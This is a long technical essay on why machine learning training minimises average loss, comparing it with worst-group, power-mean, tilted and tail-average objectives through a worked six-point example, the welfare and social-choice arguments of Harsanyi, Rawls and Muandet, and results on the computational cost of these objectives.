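# Why machine learning minimises average loss, and when other objectives are harder to compute

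## What average loss is, and what could be minimised instead

Machine learning means fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example pairs an input $x$ (a photograph, a loan application, the start of a sentence) with a recorded answer $y$, and a model $h$ turns an input into a prediction $h(x)$. Training searches a large collection of possible models for one whose predictions come close to the recorded answers. Almost everyone scores models by their average error over the training examples. This average can be low even when a model does badly on one kind of person or case, so researchers have proposed other scores and, for many of them, worked out how much more computation or data they require.

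The *loss* $\ell(h(x),y)$ is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For numerical answers a common choice is the squared loss, $(h(x)-y)^2$. For yes-or-no answers the simplest is the error count, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. *Average-loss training* picks the model with the lowest mean loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_h L(h), \qquad L(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

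Minimising average loss on the training sample is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. "Risk" means the expected loss on new data, which nobody can compute, so ERM uses the training average as an estimate. In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) describe the average as intuitive, convenient to analyse and easy to implement. They also list problems it doesn't guarantee against, such as rare disasters and poor results for under-represented groups.

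Now suppose that each example belongs to a group $g$: an age band, a dialect, a hospital. The *group loss* $L_g(h)$ is the mean loss over that group's $n_g$ members. An *aggregator* $F$ is the rule that turns the list of $K$ group losses into one number to minimise:

$$\min_h F\big(L_1(h),\dots,L_K(h)\big).$$

Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018) write the whole problem in this form in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*. If the groups do not overlap, the plain average also has this form, because $L=\sum_g (n_g/n)L_g$. A group with ten times as many members therefore gets ten times the weight. Some papers, such as *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026), weight the groups equally instead and still call the result an average.

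In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) assume that group labels are available during training but not afterwards, so the finished model cannot simply switch rules according to each person's group. The conflict arises because one model has to serve everyone.

### Six points and one slope

The lecture slides of Stanford CS221's *Machine learning* contain an example that can be solved by hand. Group A consists of the points (1,4) and (2,8), and group B consists of (5,5), (6,6), (7,7) and (8,8). The model is a straight line through the origin, $y=wx$, so training means choosing one number, $w$. Group A is fitted perfectly by $w=4$ and group B by $w=1$.

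With squared loss, the two group losses are

$$L_A(w)=\tfrac12\big[(w-4)^2+(2w-8)^2\big]=2.5\,(w-4)^2,$$

$$L_B(w)=\tfrac14(25+36+49+64)(w-1)^2=43.5\,(w-1)^2.$$

The average over all six points is $\big[5(w-4)^2+174(w-1)^2\big]/6$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $5(w-4)+174(w-1)=0$, so $w=194/179\approx 1.084$. The average loss there is 7.29, but the group loss is 21.3 for A and 0.31 for B.

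B has more points, but that accounts for only a factor of two in the ratio of 174 to 5. The rest comes from B's larger inputs, because the same error in the slope produces a larger prediction error at $x=8$ than at $x=1$. Minimising average loss can therefore disadvantage a group for reasons other than its size.

The slope that best serves the worse-off group lies between 1 and 4. As $w$ rises over this range, A's loss falls and B's rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where the curves cross, at $(4-w)/(w-1)=\sqrt{17.4}\approx 4.17$, or $w\approx 1.580$. Both groups then have a loss of 14.6, and so does the average. (The figure in the slides is 15.59, but exact arithmetic gives 14.64.) A's loss has fallen by 6.6, B's has risen by 14.3, and the average has doubled. Whether this is a good trade-off is an ethical question about the choice of aggregator. Average-loss training could also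 have computed this slope, given suitable weights on the points.

### Other things to minimise

The slope 1.580 minimises the *worst-group objective*, $\max_g L_g(h)$, also called minimax fairness or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. Sagawa and colleagues take that set to be every mixture of the known groups. No mixture has a higher loss than its worst group, so the maximum over mixtures equals the maximum over groups.

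Between the average and the maximum lies a continuum. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, studies the *power mean*

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_g q_g L_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the weights $q_g$ add up to one. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. It does not have to grow far. A bound that Manoj and Patel use implies that with $m$ equally weighted groups and $p=\log_2 m$, the power mean already lies between half the maximum and the maximum itself. For a thousand groups that is a $p$ of about 10.

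The *tilted loss* covers similar ground with exponentials in place of powers:

$$\frac1t\log\sum_g q_g\,e^{tL_g}.$$

As Li (2021) explains in *Tilted empirical risk minimization*, the tilted loss approaches the average as $t$ shrinks to zero and the maximum as $t$ grows. Li's basic formula tilts individual examples, while Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, apply it to group means, as here. The tilted loss can handle negative losses, which power means generally can't, but its tilt depends on the units. If losses are measured in cents instead of dollars, the same $t$ gives a much stronger tilt, whereas a power mean scales by the same factor as the losses.

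One popular alternative needs no groups. The *tail average*, which the literature calls conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the mean loss over the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of examples, for instance the worst 10%. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $(\cdot)_+$ for the positive part, it equals

$$\min_{c}\Big\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-c)_+\Big\},$$

where the best $c$ marks the threshold at which the tail begins. Because no group label appears in the formula, it can even out performance when the sensitive characteristic is unknown, a use that *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) discusses. A variant first averages within each subgroup and then takes the tail over subgroups; *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps the two apart.

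When the loss only counts errors, the model with the fewest errors also has the lowest tail average. If a model errs on a share $e$ of the examples, the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ is $e/\alpha$, capped at 1, which never falls as $e$ rises. Holland and Tanabe report this limitation and add that choosing the model at random can avoid it.

Unlike the other options, a *cap on the gap* keeps the average as the objective and adds a condition, $|L_A(h)-L_B(h)|\le\varepsilon$. This difference in mean loss between two groups is the disparity measure in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). The table gives the result of each choice on the six points, with groups weighted by size where weights are needed.

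| What is minimised | Slope $w$ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.084 | 21.3 | 0.31 | 7.29 |
| Tilted loss, $t=0.1$ | 1.310 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Power mean, $p=2$ | 1.317 | 18.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Tail average, worst third | 1.333 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| Average, gap at most 10 | 1.399 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Worst group | 1.580 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The tail average is smallest at a slope of exactly $w = 4/3$. Below that slope, the two worst points both belong to group A, so raising $w$ lowers the tail average. At 4/3, the loss at (8,8) rises to equal the loss at (1,4), and beyond it each further increase in $w$ adds more loss to the tail than it removes.

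A cap on the gap between the groups' losses can allow a much worse fit than necessary. The two groups have equal losses at $w=1.580$, but also at $w=0.054$, where both losses are 38.9, so even a rule requiring equal losses allows either slope. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) prefer to cap the loss itself, with $L_g(h)\le\zeta$ for every group, because forcing equal losses can worsen every group's result just to match the group that is hardest to predict. Capping the loss is closely related to the worst-group objective. If $\zeta$ is lowered to 14.64 on the six points, the only slope that meets the cap is 1.580.

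Raw group losses can also be misleading. If one hospital runs fewer tests than another, its patients' outcomes may be harder to predict with any model. Minimising the worst-group loss will then sacrifice accuracy on other patients to try to lower a loss that no model can reduce. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) therefore uses *excess loss*, $L_g(h)-L_g^{\star}$, where $L_g^{\star}$ is the lowest loss that any available model achieves on group $g$. In the six-point example, each group could reach zero loss on its own, so its excess loss equals its raw loss.

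### The vocabulary of cost

Most training uses the *gradient*, which lists the slope of the objective with respect to each adjustable number in the model. Training repeatedly moves those numbers a small step downhill. On the six points, the average has slope −5 at $w=1$, so a downhill step raises $w$. For the worst-group objective, the CS221 slides compute the gradient of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This works except where groups tie for the highest loss, as they do at $w=1.580$. The slope there is about −12 on the left and +50 on the right, and this sharp corner slows down the simplest methods.

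A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any point where every small step leads uphill is then the function's true minimum. If each example's loss is convex in the model's parameters, then so are the worst-group objective, the tail average, the tilted loss with $t>0$ and the power mean with $p\ge1$. Gap caps can make the problem non-convex. With a gap of at most 10, the permitted slopes on the six points form two separate ranges, −0.09 to 0.24 and 1.40 to 1.73. A search that starts in the first range and only moves downhill stops at an average loss of 28.8, although the second range contains a slope with an average loss of 10.2. Neural networks are not convex even without a gap cap, so for them a proof that relies on convexity is at best a guide.

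An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling the input then multiplies the time by a constant, while a running time of $2^n$ doubles with each added item. If a problem is *NP-hard*, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, though. Alabi and colleagues give the example of placing a limited number of facilities close to customers, which is NP-hard but often quick to solve on real maps.

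Minimising the average can itself be NP-hard. A standard example is finding the straight-line classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is why practitioners replace the error count with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth or convex stand-in that is easier to optimise. It is therefore more informative to compare a group objective's difficulty with that of the average than to ask whether it is hard in absolute terms. To do this, theorists assume access to a *weighted-average solver*, which accepts any weights $v_i$ on the examples and returns the model minimising $\sum_i v_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$. For the six points, the solver is the formula $w=\sum_i v_i x_i y_i\big/\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. Theorists then count how many calls to the solver a new objective requires. The resulting solution is often a *randomised predictor*, which draws one of several models at random for each query, so each group's expected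 loss is a weighted average of its losses under those models.

*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to come, with high probability, within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of the best model in the class. It depends on how flexible the class is. For yes-or-no classifiers, flexibility is measured by the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but not for any set of four, so $d=3$. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) notes that VC dimension characterises sample complexity in the standard theory of learning.

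### Three meanings of "harder"

An objective can be harder to optimise than the average in the sense that *training takes more computation*, because each step takes more work or more steps are needed. An average splits into separate terms, so a small random batch of examples gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Other objectives do not split as easily. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, point out that the threshold of the tail average depends on the whole batch of losses. Optimising group objectives directly requires the loss of an entire group before each step, which *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) identifies as a poor fit with batch training. The extra computation can be modest. Li puts the computation for tilted training at no more than twice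 that of ordinary solvers. For least squares, minimising the average requires solving one system of linear equations. Manoj and Patel get within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group error by solving about $m^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ systems for $m$ groups, ignoring logarithmic factors, and fewer if the model has few parameters.

The claim can also mean that *no fast algorithm exists*. A proof of NP-hardness establishes this for the worst instances, assuming P and NP differ. A faster chip or a cleverer implementation does not remove the difficulty, but changing the problem can, by accepting an approximate answer, allowing randomised predictors or restricting the kind of data.

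It can also mean that *learning takes more data*, however much computing power is available. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study learning from $k$ data sources at once when the noise in the labels is bounded. For a single source, the number of examples can grow as $1/\epsilon$. Across $k$ sources, unless the learner treats each one separately, it grows as $k/\epsilon^2$, so a tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

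In many problems the data suffice to determine a good model, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) describes this as a computational-statistical gap. Sometimes extra computing can make up for missing examples, or extra examples for missing computing. Showing that an objective needs only a few more calls to a solver therefore does not establish how many examples it needs, and a small sample complexity does not guarantee that training is computationally feasible.

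## Historical and axiomatic arguments for the average

The average was the standard way to value uncertain outcomes long before machine learning. Holland and Tanabe trace it to early eighteenth-century letters from Gabriel Cramer and the Bernoulli family of mathematicians. The letters describe the expected value of a gamble, which is the sum of its possible payouts, each multiplied by its probability.

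Nikolaus and Daniel Bernoulli also discussed a game for which this number is a poor guide. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2^K$ ducats, where $K$ is the number of tosses. Each possible value of $K$ adds $2^K\times 2^{-K}=1$ ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the *utility* of the payout, meaning how much it is worth to the player, and suggested measuring it by the logarithm. The average number of tosses is two, so a player with logarithmic utility (and no other money to consider) values the game at 4 ducats. In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that, for any utility without an upper limit, the expected utility is again infinite for some other choice of payouts.

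### What the expected-utility theorem proves

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the principle its modern foundation in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns one agent who chooses between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. In its usual textbook form it has four assumptions:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
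- *Transitivity*: an agent who ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$, and $q$ at least as high as $r$, ranks $p$ at least as high as $r$.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks $p$ above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The axioms imply that a utility function $u$ exists such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected $u$. The proof is short if there is a best outcome and a worst one. By continuity, every outcome $x$ is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $u(x)$ and the worst outcome otherwise. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery. This leaves only the best and worst outcomes, and the probability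 of the best one is the average of $u(x)$. The agent prefers a higher probability of the best outcome, and so prefers a higher average.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem without assuming known probabilities, by deriving the agent's personal probabilities from its choices as well.

In 1939 Abraham Wald brought expected values into statistics by treating inference as a decision in which some errors matter more than others. He introduced a function to weigh the errors and called the expected loss the "risk". Machine learning adopted this framework through the study of error counts. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis analysed how far a classifier's error rate on a sample can differ from its true error rate, for all the classifiers in a class at once. The loss in this setting can only be 0 or 1, so its mean fully determines its distribution, as Holland and Tanabe's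 account makes clear. The mean still doesn't show whom the errors affect. Vapnik's later "general setting" of learning allowed any loss and kept the mean, although two models with the same mean squared loss can have very different distributions of loss.

Computer scientists in the West mostly learned of this work in the late 1980s, and a 1992 learning model by David Haussler helped make the expected value of a general loss their standard too. Holland and Tanabe conclude that, apart from technical convenience and precedent, there is in principle no reason to prefer the mean to other summaries. Training on the mean takes less computation, for example, and many textbooks use it.

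### Why the theorem does not settle the training objective

The expected-utility theorem gives a rational developer a reason to minimise expected loss only if the loss measures what the developer cares about, as the theorem's $u$ does. Developers choose training losses largely for other reasons. *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.01, even though a yes-or-no classifier that picks the more likely answer is right at either probability. Squared loss counts one error of 10 as heavily as a hundred errors of 1, regardless of how the errors affect people.

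Suppose harm grows exponentially with the loss, so that $u=-e^{t\ell}$ for some positive $t$. Under the theorem, we should then minimise the average of $e^{t\ell}$ over examples, which selects the same model as the tilted loss applied to individual examples. The theorem therefore supports minimising the plain average of a training loss only if harm is proportional to that loss.

Even with a perfect measure of harm, the theorem applies only to one agent's choices between gambles. A patient who accepts a 10% risk of misdiagnosis in exchange for a cheaper test both bears the risk and gets the saving. If a model always misdiagnoses the same tenth of the population, the average harm is the same, but the people harmed get nothing in return.

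Independence in particular is much less compelling when several groups are involved. Take two models whose losses for groups A and B are (0, 1) and (1, 0). They are equally bad by the worst-group objective, since each has a maximum loss of 1. A randomised predictor that tosses a coin between them gives both groups an expected loss of ½, so the worst-group objective ranks it above either model. Independence rules out this ranking, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as they are. That requirement is sensible for a gambler who is indifferent between two tickets, but here the coin gives each group a chance of zero loss, whereas choosing either model outright would deny one group that chance.

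### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi tried to extend the theorem from one agent to a whole society. In his thought experiment, which *Aggregative principles of social justice* calls Harsanyi's Lottery, a social planner chooses as if they will receive the life of some member of society but don't know whose. If every life is equally likely, a planner who obeys the axioms maximises average utility. In 1955 Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on this thought experiment. If each person and the planner satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Making the weights equal requires a further argument about how to compare one person's utility with another's.

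Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, apply the lottery to predictive models. They score a model by the expected utility of a randomly chosen person subject to its decisions. The utility of a benefit $b$ is $u(b)=b^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so an extra unit of benefit adds less utility for someone who already has more. In their example, model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while model B gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. The totals are equal but A scores higher, so averaging utilities can favour equality.

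The main objection to Harsanyi is that his lottery treats other people's losses as the planner's own bad luck. Small gains for enough people can outweigh a severe harm to a few, who receive no compensation. A utility function that gives extra weight to severe harms raises the number of small gains required, but some number is still enough if the harm is finite. The philosopher John Rawls argued that this reasoning applies a principle that suits one person to a whole society, and so neglects that people have separate lives.

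In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but behind his "veil of ignorance" they have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy. Rawls holds that they would protect the lowest position, because they are choosing institutions for life and some of the possible positions are intolerable. They would therefore adopt the *difference principle*, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

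Rawls has another argument that does not depend on attitudes to risk. He argues that fair cooperation should benefit everyone relative to an equal division (Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Measuring gains from an existing distribution would not be enough, because that distribution may itself result from luck and injustice.

The standard reply, which Harsanyi pressed, is that protecting the minimum can mean giving up large gains to avoid a trivial loss. In Heidari and colleagues' example, model A gives all five people 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A strict worst-off rule ranks A above D because one person gets 0.02 less under D, even though the other four get between 0.1 and 0.5 more. The expected-utility measure ranks D higher.

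Johan Gustafsson has argued that people behind the veil would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models of this choice assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group, which is what utilitarians need to prove. The same unproven step from individual to group separates the expected-utility theorem from a theory of distribution.

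The strict rule is also harsher than what Rawls proposed. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefit of the least advantaged group, which includes more than the worst-off individuals. The worst-group objective averages the loss within each group before taking the maximum, so it is closer to Rawls's proposal than a maximum over individuals. *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) presents it as a Rawlsian remedy for algorithmic bias. But Rawls identified the least advantaged by their prospects in life, such as income and wealth, whereas the group with the highest loss under a speech recogniser could be a prosperous one with an unusual accent.

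### Fair models and a fair society

Rawls meant his principle for the major institutions of a society, taken together. Applying it to one model at a time can defeat its purpose. Suppose two developers each build a system that serves both group A and group B, and each can choose an even model with a loss of 4 for both groups. The first developer's alternative has losses of 1 for A and 5 for B, and the second developer's has losses of 5 for A and 1 for B. Under the worst-group objective, both developers choose the even model, so each group's total loss is 8. With the two uneven models, each group's total loss would be 6.

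Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, objects to Rawlsian machine learning on the grounds that meeting the difference principle in every part does not guarantee meeting it in the whole. Before this problem was raised about algorithms, Paseau and Saunders (2015) noted in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two unfair distributions can cancel out and that two fair ones can add up to an unfair result. A published response to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), suggests that broader policies such as a universal basic income may do more about inequality.

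The objection does not give average-loss training a general advantage. If the second uneven model also favoured A, with losses of 1 and 5, A's total loss across the two models would be 2 and B's would be 10. With groups of equal size, average-loss training would choose both uneven models, while the worst-group objective would have kept B's total at 8. Which rule serves the worst-off better depends on whether the same group keeps losing from one system to the next, and nobody can tell that from a single model's losses.

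### Axioms for an aggregator

Another approach is to write down what any reasonable aggregator should satisfy and see which formulas survive. Cousins does this for non-negative group losses, with weights on the groups, by adapting axioms that economists use for welfare:

- *Monotonicity*: if one group's loss rises and no other group's falls, the aggregate rises.
- *Symmetry*: swapping the names of the groups, along with their weights, changes nothing.
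- *Continuity*: tiny changes in the losses cannot cause a jump in the ranking of models.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: if a group has the same loss under two models, the size of that loss does not affect which model is better.
- *Scale*: multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies the aggregate by the same constant, and if every group has a loss of 1, so does the aggregate.
- *Transfer*: if the mean loss stays the same and every group's loss moves closer to it, or at least no further away, the aggregate does not rise.

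The first four axioms require the aggregator to rank models by a sum $\sum_g q_g f(L_g)$, where $f$ is an increasing function and the $q_g$ are the weights. The scale axiom restricts $f$ to a power or a logarithm, a result known as the Debreu–Gorman theorem, and fixes the units of the answer, so only the power means $M_p$ remain. The transfer axiom then requires $p\ge1$, because with a smaller $p$, spreading the losses more unequally around the same mean would count as an improvement.

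The average and the maximum are therefore the two ends of the permitted range, although the maximum is only a limit of power means and breaks two of the axioms. It violates monotonicity because it can stay the same when a group other than the worst gets worse. It also violates independence because a group with the same loss under both models can affect which model is preferred. Suppose two models have losses of (4, 4) and (1, 5) on two groups. If a third group has a loss of 10 under both models, they tie with a maximum of 10, but if its loss is 0 under both, the model with losses of (4, 4) has the lower maximum.

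How convincing the result is depends mostly on the independence and scale axioms. Anyone who cares about gaps between groups will reject independence, because for them the comparison depends on the third group's position. The scale axiom excludes the tilted loss, which can rank models differently when the loss is measured in different units.

Cousins applies the axioms directly to losses because converting losses into utilities can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has error rates of 0 and 0.20 for two groups of equal weight and another has 0.14 for both. The second model has a slightly lower power mean of errors with $p=2$, at 0.140 against 0.141. But the first model ranks higher on the geometric mean of accuracies, a standard welfare function that also rewards equality, at 0.894 against 0.860. Cousins finds that, in general, no welfare function of the accuracies reproduces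 a given power mean of the errors, except at the two ends of the family.

No axiom on the list selects a particular $p$. The average follows if we add the axiom that raising one group's loss by the same amount under every model should not affect the choice of model. This axiom would suit someone who trusts differences in loss but not levels. For example, switching from raw to excess losses never changes which model has the lowest average, though it can change which group counts as the worst. The ranking of models by maximum loss stays the same when the same increasing function, such as squaring, is applied to every loss, because it depends on levels of loss and not on the size of differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls comparisons of differences "unit comparisons" and comparisons of levels "level comparisons". The choice between the average and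 the maximum depends largely on which kind of comparison is meaningful for the loss in question.

### Muandet's theorem

Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, appears to offer a much stronger defence of average-loss training. He considers a learner with data from three or more sources, such as hospitals, phones or demographic groups, and shows that ERM is the only method that satisfies a few reasonable-looking axioms. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, cite the theorem as an advantage of ERM.

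However, "ERM" in Muandet's theorem means minimising the average loss on *one* source and ignoring the others. Singh and colleagues, like most practitioners, use the term to mean minimising the average loss over the pooled data. Muandet points out the difference in a footnote. He presents the theorem as bad news, and it is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that any voting rule meeting certain conditions makes one voter a dictator.

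The axioms require the learner to be consistent, so that a model it chooses from a large class remains its choice in any subset of that class that contains it. A matching condition applies to ties. If one model has a lower loss than another on every source, the learner must choose it over the other (*Pareto optimality*). The choice may depend only on how the available models rank on each source (*independence of irrelevant hypotheses*). Rescaling or shifting the losses on any source must not change the choice, even if the constants differ between sources (*invariance restriction*).

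To show that these axioms lead to a dictator, we call a set of sources decisive if the learner follows it whenever its members agree. By Pareto optimality, the set of all sources is decisive. Suppose a decisive set is divided into two parts. Both parts rank model $f$ above $g$, the first ranks $f$ above $h$, and the second ranks $h$ above $g$. The learner must put $f$ above $g$ because the whole set is decisive. If the learner puts $h$ at least level with $f$, it must also put $h$ above $g$, though only the second part had to rank them that way. Otherwise it puts $f$ above $h$, though only the first part had to rank them that way. Because only rankings can count, one of the two parts must itself be decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive set to a single source, which is the dictator. If a further axiom forbids dictators, no method satisfies all the axioms.

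Pooled average loss fails the invariance restriction. For the six points from the CS221 slides, multiplying group A's losses by 34.8 doesn't change how the slopes rank by A's loss, but it moves the slope with the lowest pooled average loss from 1.084 to 2.5. An argument for average-loss training can hardly rest on this restriction, because the restriction rules out such training.

The theorem depends on its ban on comparing losses across sources. Muandet attributes the ban to the invariance restriction, which he discusses relaxing. But his formal version of independence also imposes the ban, because rescaling and shifting a source's losses never change its ranking. Dropping the invariance restriction alone would therefore change nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weaker version of independence, which requires the same choice between two options only when their numerical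 values are the same. With that version and no invariance restriction, the pooled average and the maximum both satisfy all the remaining axioms, so the impossibility disappears and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

Whether the ban is reasonable depends on the application. Muandet imagines a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 that cuts the loss equally at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and Siriraj Hospital in Thailand, and asks whether the improvement is the same at both. If nobody can tell, adding the two losses has no clear meaning. The same problem would affect every objective that combines group losses, including the average, which counts a unit of loss as equally bad wherever it occurs.

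Singh and colleagues also prove their own theorem, which does concern the pooled average. Suppose the inputs reveal each person's group and the model class is rich enough to apply a separate rule to each group. Average-loss training then achieves the lowest possible training loss for every group at once. Otherwise, using a better rule for one group would lower the overall average, which training has already minimised. Under these conditions, the average and worst-group objectives give the worst-off group the same training loss. The six points do not meet these conditions, because a single slope has to fit both groups.

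## Proofs about the cost of training

Several aggregators satisfy the axioms, and none of the axioms concerns computation. The average has its clearest advantage in computation, because a training procedure can estimate an average from a few examples.

### Random batches

Let $w$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a model and $\ell_i(w)$ for its loss on example $i$. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients:

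$$\nabla L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i(w).$$

If we average the gradients of a few randomly chosen examples, the result will be off in one direction or another, but its expected value is exactly $\nabla L(w)$, so it is an *unbiased* estimate. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes a small downhill step after each random batch, and over many steps the errors largely cancel.

Suppose that every loss is convex, that no loss changes by more than the distance $w$ moves, and that the best model lies within a distance of 1 from the starting point. SGD then comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest average loss after roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ gradients, each computed on a single example. This number doesn't depend on the number of examples $n$. For $\epsilon=0.001$, SGD needs about a million gradients, whether the dataset has a million examples or a billion. Arjevani, Daniely and colleagues (2020),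 in *On the Complexity of Minimizing Convex Finite Sums Without Using the Indices*, note that this makes SGD well suited to very large datasets and moderate accuracy.

Higher accuracy is affordable too if the losses are *smooth*, meaning that their gradients change gradually. *Variance reduction* computes the full gradient once, at a reference point $\tilde w$, and then updates it using single examples:

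$$\nabla\ell_i(w)-\nabla\ell_i(\tilde w)+\nabla L(\tilde w).$$

This estimate is also unbiased, and its error shrinks as $w$ and $\tilde w$ both approach the best model. The fastest versions need about $n+\sqrt{n/\epsilon}$ gradients. For a million examples and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is little more than one pass over the data, ignoring constant factors.

Averaging over random batches recovers the mean loss but generally not the maximum. If four examples have losses of 0, 2, 4 and 10, the six possible pairs have means of 1, 2, 5, 3, 6 and 7, which average 4, the true mean. Their maxima are 2, 4, 10, 4, 10 and 10, which average 6.67, although the true maximum is 10. Drawing more pairs does not help, because the average of their maxima converges to 6.67. The maxima of batches of three average 8.5, and only a batch of all four always gives the true maximum.

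The gradient has the same problem. The gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of the loss on the worst example alone, and half of the six pairs leave that example out. A random batch of 100 from a million examples leaves it out 9,999 times in 10,000, and the training step then lowers the loss on some other example.

### Counting errors is hard even on average

These guarantees require a convex loss, and the error count is not convex. Finding the straight-line classifier, or *half-space*, that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data is NP-hard in general, but if some half-space makes none, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that even when some half-space classifies 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that gets 51% right is NP-hard.

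Gradients don't help here, because moving the line slightly usually changes no predictions, so the error count stays flat and then jumps. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a score $s$ whose sign is the prediction, a common surrogate loss is the *hinge loss*, $(1-ys)_+$. It is zero for a confident correct answer and rises linearly as $ys$ falls below 1. It is at least 1 for every mistake, so the mean hinge loss is never below the error rate. It is also convex in $w$ when the score is linear in $w$, so SGD can minimise it.

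But the model with the lowest surrogate loss need not make the fewest mistakes. Suppose five points lie at $x=1$ with the label $+1$, one point lies at $x=10$ with the label $-1$, and the score is $s=wx$. Any positive $w$ makes one mistake and any negative $w$ makes five. The total hinge loss is

$$5(1-w)_++(1+10w)_+,$$

which is lowest at $w=-0.1$, where it equals 5.5. For every positive $w$ it is above 6. Minimising the surrogate selects a classifier that gets five of the six points wrong, because one distant point pulls harder than five near ones.

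The average is therefore easy to minimise only when the loss being averaged is a convenient one. A fair comparison between the average and other ways of aggregating losses uses the same convex surrogate for each.

### The worst single example

The strictest way to combine individual losses is to take their maximum, $\max_i\ell_i(w)$. This is the worst-group objective with each example as its own group. One familiar case is the hard-margin support vector machine, which maximises the distance from the dividing line to the nearest training point.

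The simplest method computes all $n$ losses, finds the largest and takes a step that lowers it. Under the same assumptions as for SGD, it needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, or a million passes over the data at $\epsilon=0.001$. If the losses are slightly smooth, older methods need about $1/\epsilon$ passes, or a thousand.

Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, worked out how far anyone can improve on this. They count queries, where one query picks an example and a value of $w$ and returns that example's loss and gradient. For any algorithm, including randomised ones, they construct $n$ convex losses on which it needs on the order of

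$$n\,\epsilon^{-2/3}$$

queries. At $\epsilon=0.001$ this is 100 passes over the data, up to constant factors.

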